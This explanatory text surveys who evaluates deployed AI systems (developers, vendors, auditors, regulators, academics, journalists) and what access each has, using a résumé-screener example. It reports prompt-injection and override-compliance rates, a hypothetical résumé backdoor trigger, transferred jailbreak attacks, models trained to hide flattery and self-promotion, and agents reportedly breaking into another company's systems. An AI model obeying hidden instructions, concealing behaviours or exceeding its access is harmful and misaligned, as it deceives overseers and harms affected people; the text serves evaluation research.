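# Who Evaluates Deployed AI Systems: Types of Evaluator, and What Each Needs to Know

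## The people and organisations around a deployed AI system

Organisations use AI systems to sort job applications, answer customers, write code and draft medical notes. An organisation deploys a system when it starts using it in its own work or services, and from then on the system's mistakes affect people. The company that built the underlying model, its customers, hired auditors, government institutes, researchers, reporters and sometimes the people affected all test such systems. They examine different things, with different information and for different reasons, so two competent evaluations of what sounds like the same system can disagree without either being wrong.

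For example, an employer that receives more job applications than its recruiters can read might buy a screening product from a software vendor. The product compares each résumé with the job advert and gives the recruiter a score. To do this, it uses a general-purpose AI model, which can handle almost any task involving text. The vendor buys access to this model from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models.

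The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June that a US federal judge had refused to dismiss hiring-discrimination claims against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications.

### From model to deployed system

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. The product is what the vendor builds around the model: written instructions (the prompt), software that extracts text from résumés, a scoring scale, and rules about who may override a score. The deployed system is the product as this employer runs it, with its own job adverts, cut-off score and applicants, and with recruiters who may or may not follow the ranking.

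Choices that the model developer does not make, such as how a prompt is structured, can greatly change how a deployed system behaves. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built a résumé screener and tested it with four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles. Numerical scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When a model compared two résumés, the order in which it received them affected its choice. When users without the necessary authority asked the screener to override its decision, it complied about 65% of the time. Compliance fell to 1% once the prompt clearly separated the user's permissions, the screening policy and the résumé text. The same kind of change cut compliance with instructions hidden inside a résumé from about 96% to below 6%. The benefit varied between models. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for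 deployment as a property of the configured system and not of the model alone.

Details an employer adds to the prompt can also change the results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple hiring tests in which models instructed to avoid bias showed almost none. When they added a real company's name, location and culture statement, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The simple test was accurate for the conditions it covered, but an employer who relied on it would have been misled about its own screening.

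A vendor that upgrades its model could reverse the direction of a bias without changing anything else in the product. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with distinctively Black names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in the other direction.

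Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), who work at Microsoft, argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product may inherit a model's tendency without inheriting the measured rate, or the safety conclusion drawn from that rate. They stress that a product's access controls can stop a model's failure from doing any harm, but that a product can also fail in ways no model test covers. For example, a security assistant may accurately summarise the scans it ran but never have scanned the machines that mattered.

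Even a good test of the deployed system goes out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the incoming data shift, people change their behaviour in response to the system, and new uses appear. In hiring, for example, applicants learn to tailor their applications to the software.

Tests of the model alone are still useful. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating whole systems, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, but acknowledges that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory becomes a test of its searching. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), using automated driving as its example, similarly distinguishes controlled benchmarks, which measure performance under defined conditions, from operational data, which show behaviour in real environments. A vendor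 choosing between two models needs benchmark results, while an employer that wants to know whether its own screening is fair mostly needs operational data.

### Evaluation, audit and red-teaming

Evaluation is a broader term than auditing or red-teaming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

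Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use these words loosely. Official definitions do not settle who does the work. *AI Red Teaming*, a page by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes structured testing that often happens in collaboration with the developer. So a reader told only that someone "red-teamed" the screening product doesn't know whether an outsider was involved.

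Evaluators also differ in what they check a system against. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, separates tests of whether a system performs as its maker claims from tests against criteria independent of the maker. Suppose the vendor claims that its scores agree with those of experienced recruiters. The claim could be true even if the product discriminates, because the recruiters may have discriminated too.

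### What an evaluator can get at

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary for access. An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, for example by submitting a résumé and reading the score. An evaluator with white-box access can also examine the model's weights and the internal activity they produce, and can retrain the model to see what it might do after modification. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as documents, training data, logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. Intermediate forms exist, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out graded levels.

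*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and an auditor can query the system repeatedly at little cost. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thought to try.

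Karvonen and Marks show that access to a model's internals can help evaluators reduce bias. They found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralising these patterns brought the race and gender gaps in the models' decisions below 2.5% in every scenario they tested. Reading the models' written reasoning had not revealed the bias, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for skewed decisions.

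White-box access does not include outside-the-box access, so an evaluator could have every weight in the model and still not know where the employer set its cut-off. Access also always concerns a particular layer. The vendor in the example knows its own product thoroughly but may have only black-box access to the model inside it.

### Who might test the screening system

The model developer knows the most about the model because it holds the weights, the training data and its own test results, published or not. It is also usually the only party that can retrain the model. But it sees little of what any one employer does, and its motives are mixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a structural conflict of interest in which the company that judges whether its system is safe enough to release is also competing on speed and market position, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow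 their scope or sign off early. However, a public failure would hurt the company too.

The vendor wrote the prompts and scoring rules and can test each version before customers get it. It may also hold real job applications, which can be used for testing. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) uses real résumés to compare the accuracy and bias of several general-purpose models with those of a production hiring model. A bad result costs the vendor sales and possibly damages in court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in its November filings that it made none of the disputed decisions and that each customer switches on and configures the features. Those are a defendant's arguments, and the hearing is set for March 2027. But more than 11,500 organisations use the software, so a single test by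 the vendor seems unlikely to cover every configuration.

Only the employer knows its cut-off, sees whom its recruiters rejected and learns, months later, how well the people it hired performed. It may not understand how the product works, and NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* warns that a supplier's tolerance for risk may not match the buyer's. The employer wants good hires and no lawsuits, but fear of lawsuits can discourage it from looking closely for disparities, because a plaintiff could use a written record of one as evidence. Bogen notes that legal advisers may resist documenting internal assessments for this reason.

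A hired audit firm depends on what its client provides. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit in the past year. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 such audits they could find, by 11 auditors. The central calculation compares selection rates between groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screen, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. That just satisfies the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination.

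The weakness of these audits is in their data. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that all were women. If none of them passed, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 0.27; if all of them passed, it would be 90/150, or 0.6. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was still 28%. Bogen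 also points out that an audit firm may soften its findings simply because it wants to be hired again.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, sometimes before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, their testing identified safety issues that developers then addressed. In the hiring case, they would probably examine the underlying model but not the screening product. They also have concerns beyond safety. For example, NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, lists the adoption of AI across the US economy among the centre's focus areas.

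A regulator may be able to compel answers, but it has to know where to look, and it is blamed when it misses something. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Even with legal powers, an evaluator can obtain only records that exist. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained through the court process contain no ages.

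Academics often work through the same paid interface as any other customer. Gao and colleagues did this, using their own prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. That let them compare fourteen models on equal terms, but they did not test any vendor's product or any employer's cut-off. Academics need publishable results. Journalists need a story that will withstand scrutiny, and they rarely have technical access beyond the public product, though they can talk to staff and rejected applicants and sometimes obtain documents. Bogen counts both groups among the most independent evaluators because they choose their own questions and publish what they find, sometimes without the company knowing it was being evaluated.

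Job applicants have the most at stake in an AI screening system but see the least of how it works. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports one plaintiff's allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. Applicants cannot tell from a rejection email whether a person or a program made the decision, and a single applicant cannot compute a selection rate.

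Suppose the vendor, an audit firm and a university group each run the same paired-résumé test on the screening product and find no gap between White and Black names. The calculation is the same, but the vendor may have chosen a flattering configuration, the audit firm may have needed its client's permission to publish, and the university group may never have learned the employer's cut-off. Writers on auditing usually sort evaluators into first, second and third parties, though they disagree about where the boundaries are. Evaluators' access, their control over the evaluation and the questions they are well placed to answer do not match these categories neatly. Which of these differences should decide how an evaluator designs a test, and how much others should trust the result?

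## Classification by relationship to the developer

Evaluators can be usefully classified by their ties to the developer because those ties are visible before anyone has a result, and they predict which way the result will lean. An evaluation involves many judgement calls about what to test, when to stop and what to publish. If the evaluator's income depends on the product, many of those calls will probably favour the product, even if nobody lies. For example, an employer might read three reports of "no gap between White and Black names", from the vendor, an audit firm and a university group. The employer cannot easily repeat the tests, and it cannot see which configurations an evaluator tried and dropped or which results nobody published, but it can usually find out who employs the evaluator and who paid.

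*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) supports this argument with cases. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. According to press reports, Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it but handled publication itself. According to *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), HireVue released only selected findings from an already limited audit, and critics dismissed the exercise as public relations. Something visibly went wrong in each of these cases, so they show how ties to the developer can distort an evaluation but not how often they do.

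Ties to the developer can also prevent an evaluation. Farley and Lansang quote ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, who says company lawyers object that the company would lose plausible deniability if an audit found a problem it could not fix. O'Neil calls this "the most common reason I don't get a job". A 2021 US case against the advertising company OpenX supports the lawyers' concern. To win civil penalties under a children's privacy law, the government needed to show "actual knowledge". A human review of the company's algorithmic decisions supplied that knowledge, which the algorithm's decisions alone would not have done.

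The choice of what to evaluate can also be biased. Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors tend to choose problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness while neglecting harder questions about privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. A résumé-screening vendor could likewise publish impact ratios every year without ever checking whether its scores predict job performance.

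If the direction of an evaluator's bias is known, a reader can correct for it. A vendor's report that its own product scores women lower is more credible because it comes from the vendor, which had reason to keep quiet. The same vendor's report of "no gap" warrants less trust. On this view, an evaluator's class helps a reader judge how much to discount its findings, which makes the classification useful even though some employees are scrupulous and some outsiders are careless.

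### Where the labels come from

The numbering of parties comes from conformity assessment, the business of showing that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Two international standards bodies publish the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It sorts evaluators by whose side they are on:

- A first party provides the thing under assessment, or is itself that thing. Designers, owners, investors and promoters all count.
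- A second party has a user's interest in it. Purchasers and potential customers are the obvious examples.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

ISO/IEC requires a third party to have no user's interest in the product. It therefore counts consumer advocacy groups as second parties, along with regulators that apply product laws to protect consumers and the public, although both would be third parties in ordinary speech. A buyer who wants a cheap, safe product is no more neutral than the seller, and under ISO/IEC's scheme an evaluator that favors either side is not neutral.

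Control matters more than employment in this scheme. A consultant from another firm who acts for the provider and under its control is still a first party. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's "control or authority", and defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. Payment is not part of the definitions, so a certification firm paid by a manufacturer can be a third party, provided the manufacturer does not control its work.

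The labels also depend on what is being evaluated. The employer is a second party when it evaluates the vendor's product and a first party when it evaluates its own hiring process. ISO/IEC warns against confusing these labels with the parties to a contract, but much of the writing on AI audits makes this mistake.

Software engineers arrived at a different scheme. For spacecraft and weapons, customers wanted a separate team to check that software matched its specification (verification) and did the job it was for (validation). The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which came out of a review of Space Shuttle software, calls independence the most misunderstood feature of this work and divides it into three kinds. The engineering association IEEE (2005) uses the same three in its standard:

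- Technical independence: the checkers did not help to build the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. A fresh viewpoint helps them to catch errors that people close to the work overlook.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence: somebody other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer cannot cut the money when the schedule slips.

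IEEE grades each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal. In the "classical" arrangement, all three kinds are rigorous, and regulations and standards generally require this arrangement where a failure could kill people. In the "internal" arrangement, all three are conditional, and the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not write the software. In the "embedded" arrangement, all three are minimal, and the developer's staff work beside the development team and mainly make sure that everyone follows procedure. Some writers on AI instead use "embedded" for outsiders who work inside a developer. IEEE has since issued newer editions, including IEEE (2017), which was replaced in October 2025. NASA's *IV&V Overview* still attributes the same three kinds to IEEE.

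Under this scheme, a consultant hired by the screening vendor can be independent in some respects but not others, which a single first-, second- or third-party label cannot show. The consultant may have excellent technical independence. Managerial independence is poor if the vendor chooses which features to test and must approve the report, and financial independence is poor because the vendor controls the fee.

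The grades are open to argument. In the "modified" arrangement, the main contractor manages the whole project and picks the firm that checks the software. IEEE rates its financial independence as rigorous because the checking has its own budget, but the National Academies point out that the checkers get their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. Real offices can be just as hard to grade. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but some of its money came from the programme. Today a separate directorate funds NASA's verification programme, though projects may still pay for services directly.

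Neither the National Academies nor IEEE treats greater separation as always better. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. IEEE therefore describes an "integrated" arrangement, in which checkers with their own management and budget sit in on the developers' reviews and give up some technical independence in return for faster feedback. A vendor that changes its prompts every few weeks may have little use for a thorough report on last quarter's version.

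### Rival definitions in AI auditing

Writers on AI adopted the terms "first-party," "second-party" and "third-party" without agreeing on what they mean. They disagree mainly about how to classify firms that the developer hires.

Raji and colleagues describe a conventional division of auditors into three types. A first party is a company auditing its own products. A second party is a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, or someone the counterparty hires. A third party is an "ostensibly" independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Their example of a third-party audit is the human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar by the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged. They separately distinguish internal oversight, by anyone with an employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, by people with neither. The Myanmar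 assessment is therefore both a third-party audit and internal oversight. They also use the party labels inconsistently, discussing ORCAA, which HireVue hired in much the same way, under conflicts of interest in "first or second party audits".

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, distinguish second from third parties by whether they have a contract with the developer. Second parties are the developer's contractors, including the big consulting firms. They warn that such firms risk "audit washing", in which an auditor caters to its client and so lends the system respectability. Third parties have no contract with the developer and include researchers, journalists, regulators, law firms, users and affected communities. They add that a regulator is not genuinely independent when it audits a system that the state runs.

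*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls an organisation's own staff internal auditors and the independent firms it hires external auditors, rather than first-party and second-party auditors. It reserves "third-party" for auditors the organisation did not hire. Farley and Lansang use the same three terms but define a third-party auditor more narrowly, as someone who works without the audited company's knowledge or approval. On the next page, they use "third-party" in a second sense when they describe external auditors as "third-party entities that are hired".

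Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, draw an unusual line between first and second parties. They define a first party as a member of the team that built the system. A second party can be another team in the same company, a related organisation or a customer, provided it works from internal information. They attribute this explanation to an ISO standard for certification bodies, but under ISO/IEC's own vocabulary another team in the same company is a first party. Under their definition, a vendor could advertise an audit by another of its own teams as a "second-party audit". However, they call both kinds internal and say that both may involve a conflict of interest.

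*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent) evaluation. It credits third parties with a wider range of expertise, faster responses to new problems and no conflicts of interest. The last advantage is partly true by definition, since the paper defines third-party evaluation as independent. Farley and Lansang object that outsiders have goals of their own, which may be narrow. A campaigner who sets out to prove discrimination also has a bias, though checking who pays them would not reveal it.

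The table classifies four evaluators of the screening product under each scheme. The employer is testing the vendor's product, not its own hiring process. Where a definition does not determine the label, the entry gives the condition the label depends on.

| Scheme | Consultant whom the vendor hires | Employer testing the product | Regulator | Unhired journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | First-party if the vendor controls the work, otherwise third-party | Second-party | Second-party if it protects consumers or the public | Third-party if the journalist has no user's interest |
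| Raji and colleagues | Third-party audit, but internal oversight | Second-party | Third-party | External oversight, by convention not an audit |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Second-party | Unclear: a customer has a contract, but "users" are third parties | Third-party | Third-party |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External | Third-party, read literally | Third-party | Third-party |
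| Benbouzid and colleagues | Third-party, with internal information | Second-party, with internal information | Third-party with internal information, otherwise "black box audit" | "Black box audit" |
| Longpre and colleagues | Second-party | No clear place | Third-party | Third-party |
| Farley and Lansang | External | No clear place | No clear place | Third-party |

The consultant's label varies most between schemes. The same person doing the same work for the same fee may be classed as a first, second or third party, or as "external". Hartmann and colleagues would class ORCAA's audit of HireVue as second-party, Farley and Lansang as external, and Benbouzid and colleagues as third-party if ORCAA had inside information. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the label would depend on how far HireVue controlled the work, which an outsider would struggle to establish.

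The employer's classification varies nearly as much between schemes, for a different reason. ISO/IEC's scheme was developed around buyers and sellers, so it has an obvious place for a customer's test. Most of the AI writers have in mind a company and its critics, and a paying customer is neither. This gap matters because an employer wants good hires, which gives it a reason to want accurate results, and a hired consultant lacks that reason.

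The classification of regulators and journalists seems more settled, at least among writers on AI. Neither has a commercial tie to the vendor, but giving them the same label obscures how much their powers and access differ.

These definitions serve different purposes. Hartmann and colleagues want civil society to have access to AI systems, so it makes sense for them to separate paid firms from everyone else. Benbouzid and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volkswagen, were designing a procedure for companies, and whether an auditor can request internal documents matters a great deal to such a procedure. The labels cause confusion when readers carry them from one setting into another. In response to this confusion, Raji and colleagues sensibly suggest looking at the specific arrangements: who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, which standards apply and what has to happen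 after the audit.

### Why journalists' work often does not count as an audit

Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profits with some of the most important discoveries of bias in automated systems, and with the lawsuits, hearings and product recalls that followed. They note, however, that this work is not conventionally counted as auditing, because they define a third-party audit as involving a body engaged for the purpose and, typically, standards fixed in advance. Under ISO/IEC, too, the requirements must exist before an audit begins. Nobody engages a reporter to investigate a screening product, and the investigation may start from a rejected applicant's complaint rather than a standard.

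Evaluators also differ in their access to confidential information. Auditors had some way to get it in every established audit scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from financial accounts to nursing homes, but outside evaluators of AI usually do not. Farley and Lansang conclude that outsiders whom the company has not hired are "hardly auditors at all", because meaningful results require some cooperation and an outsider can only speculate about a system's data and design. Companies can also block outsiders' work. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying whether its advertising system amplified political misinformation, saying they had broken its terms of service.

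An older use of the word "audit" conflicts with this convention. Hartmann and colleagues write that government economists ran the original "audit studies" to look for racial discrimination in housing, and that social scientists later adopted the method as a field experiment. They also cite a definition of an audit as a systematic evaluation by an external third party. The paired-résumé tests that Gao and colleagues ran on fourteen models resemble the original audit studies, so a sociologist would call them audits, though an accountant might not. Raji and colleagues themselves write of the "Gender Shades audit", a study of face recognition that the Algorithmic Justice League ran without being hired to, so they seem to be reporting the convention more than defending it.

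Whether a study counts as an audit depends on its procedure and does not directly reflect its quality. The distinction still matters to anyone reading a vendor's claims, because a vendor could truthfully say "No audit has found discrimination" about a product even if a newspaper and two universities had each found some.

### Reading the words "third-party audited"

If the vendor's brochure describes the product only as "third-party audited", the employer can infer that the vendor claims someone other than its own staff did the audit. Under every scheme in the table, "third-party" excludes at least the vendor's own staff.

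An employer told that a product has had a third-party audit does not know whether the vendor paid for it, whether the auditor chose the questions or was free to publish the answers, or whether the product passed. Raji and colleagues give an example of a third-party audit that the audited company commissioned, and ISO/IEC notes that an assessment can demonstrate that the requirements are not met. The employer also does not know what the auditor examined, which under New York City's law may be mostly other employers' data.

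A respected outsider's name can mislead in a similar way. The face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that the claim did not address the legal and ethical challenges to how Clearview had obtained its face images. Even if true, the claim identifies only whose method the test followed, not who ran the test or paid for it.

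When an auditor has no tie to the vendor, readers need not discount its findings for self-interest, but they still have other reasons for doubt. NIST, the US standards institute, was not selling face recognition when it regularly tested vendors' systems. But according to Raji and colleagues, its tests did not measure demographic differences until the Gender Shades study and its aftermath in 2019. As a result, NIST failed for years to detect that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues attribute such failures to limited capacity. They make a similar complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration, which largely relies on companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical AI.

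Evaluators with close ties to the developer can still find problems, and they may be able to act on them before the system is in use. Farley and Lansang report that in 2015 an internal review at Amazon halted the deployment of a résumé-screening system that discriminated. They add that the review was not transparent and showed no sign of following an established standard, and that smaller companies could not afford internal review teams.

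An evaluator's ties to the developer are a useful guide to its motives but a poor guide to whether it will examine the right things. An unexplained "no gap" from a vendor, or from a firm whose report the vendor had to approve, deserves less trust than one from an evaluator with no stake in the result, though whether payment alone is enough to compromise an evaluator is disputed. But NIST, which had no stake in the products, did not run the comparison that mattered, and Amazon's reviewers found the fault despite having a stake.

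A more useful brochure would state who did the testing, who decided what to test and publish, and who controlled the money. These roughly match IEEE's three kinds of independence. It would also state what the evaluator could see. Benbouzid and colleagues treat access and the auditor's relationship to the developer as separate dimensions of their classification. A certifier who reads the vendor's internal test results and a reporter with an ordinary customer account may be equally free of ties to the vendor, but the reporter cannot find a fault that appears only in the internal results.

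## Classification by information and access

Some researchers classify evaluators by what they can examine, whoever employs or pays them.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) takes this position on investigations that follow an incident. It defines investigators by what each can obtain, not by institutional role, because the same organisation may have different access in different cases. In its invented example, an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the documents the assistant consulted, so it can replay events, but it cannot inspect the underlying model. The model's supplier can inspect the model and check whether somebody tampered with the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs, so it has to experiment on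 a stand-in model and can reach only a low-confidence conclusion about the cause.

An evaluator's role is a rough guide to its access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* associates internal teams with white-box access, trusted third-party auditors with partial access, and outside researchers and users with black-box access. It associates regulators with partial or full access, but the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example has almost none. Both are realistic, since a regulator's access depends on its legal powers and on how far the company cooperates.

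### Why black-box access may not be enough

The argument comes from Casper and colleagues, who wrote in early 2024. Until then, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access and a little documentation. They object that such an audit can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but that no finite number of queries can prove that a failure does not exist. For instance, a screening model might have a backdoor that makes it give full marks to any résumé containing a particular phrase. It would score all other résumés normally, and a tester would be very unlikely to try that phrase.

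Black-box access also hides what each part of a system contributes. If the vendor's product adjusts the model's scores before showing them, a tester cannot tell a fair model from a biased one whose scores have been corrected, and the bias could reappear when the vendor changes the correction. A developer that learns the test cases can also correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

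With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, instead of trying changes at random. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An evaluator can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability comes back quickly, the developer's safety training had suppressed it without removing it.

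Evaluators can sometimes use a model's internals to argue that a problem is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of even-handed answers. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. That evidence would still depend on how well evaluators had searched, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

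Outside-the-box access lets an auditor read the developer's test results and concentrate on what the developer did not test, or use the training data to trace a fault to its source.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* starts instead with the limits of inside information. The same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave very differently. An auditor who has seen only those therefore cannot say how the finished system behaves, whereas a query shows what it does with at least one input. The paper also gives a case in which inside information would have helped. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave reactions such as the angry face five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula might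 have raised the issue earlier. The two papers disagree less than it first appears, since both treat black-box access as useful but not always sufficient.

### Measuring what access adds

Much of this argument concerns what each kind of access makes possible in principle. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much difference access made on three tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's access to the audited model, its number of queries and its size.

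The first task, which resembles a bias audit, is to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all but the smaller probes. Revealing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box tester can collect.

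Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. The average rose by 0.08 when the probes were also given the number behind the prediction. Adding the last of the model's internal layers raised it by a further 0.06, and adding the first raised it by another 0.05.

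The third task was to detect when four openly available language models were lying. A probe with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, which scored 0.90. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. But these probes were trained on only one kind of lie. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, extra access made the results slightly worse.

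For the screening product, these results suggest that an auditor looking for a gap between groups should ask for more résumés before asking for the weights. An auditor who suspects the vendor of faking answers should ask for the weights first. The exact trade-offs probably won't apply to real audits, since the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each.

An evaluator with deeper access also needs tools that can use it. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, and not to confess to them. They gave an AI agent various tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. The most successful tools were black-box ones that used other models to question the target in varied ways. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another. However,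 Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. These results raise doubts about whether today's white-box tools always justify the effort of getting access, but they are not a reason to refuse it, since an evaluator with white-box access can still use black-box tools.

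### Model access, information and time

An evaluator also needs time to use its access and information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* therefore treats access to the model, information about the model, and time as three separate dimensions. The paper covers tests for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, but the dimensions apply more widely.

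Its black-box category includes more access than an ordinary customer has. The evaluator may get versions of the model from different stages of training, the model's written reasoning, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the safety filters. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further, on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access adds full control over the internals and direct access to the filters.

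The information covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations and its safety measures. Disclosure on each subject can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's evaluations, minimal disclosure is an assurance about the results, substantial disclosure describes the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts. METR, a non-profit evaluator, once received minimal disclosure when OpenAI attested that its own findings did not contradict METR's.

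Time is often the scarcest of the three. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Working on site does not make up for missing access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but, according to Goyal and colleagues, could not query the main model involved.

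The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. It does describe three standards a developer might meet. "Best practice" means methods that developers already accept as the best available, "the state of the art" goes beyond that to the forefront of research, and "more innovative" processes go further still. The taxonomy combines its dimensions into three Access Levels (ALs), one for each standard, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

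| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the extra versions and filter controls described above | Minimal, though substantial on safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models that pose low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, word probabilities, the safety filters' responses | Substantial: tool settings, detailed methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities than their predecessors | "The state of the art" |
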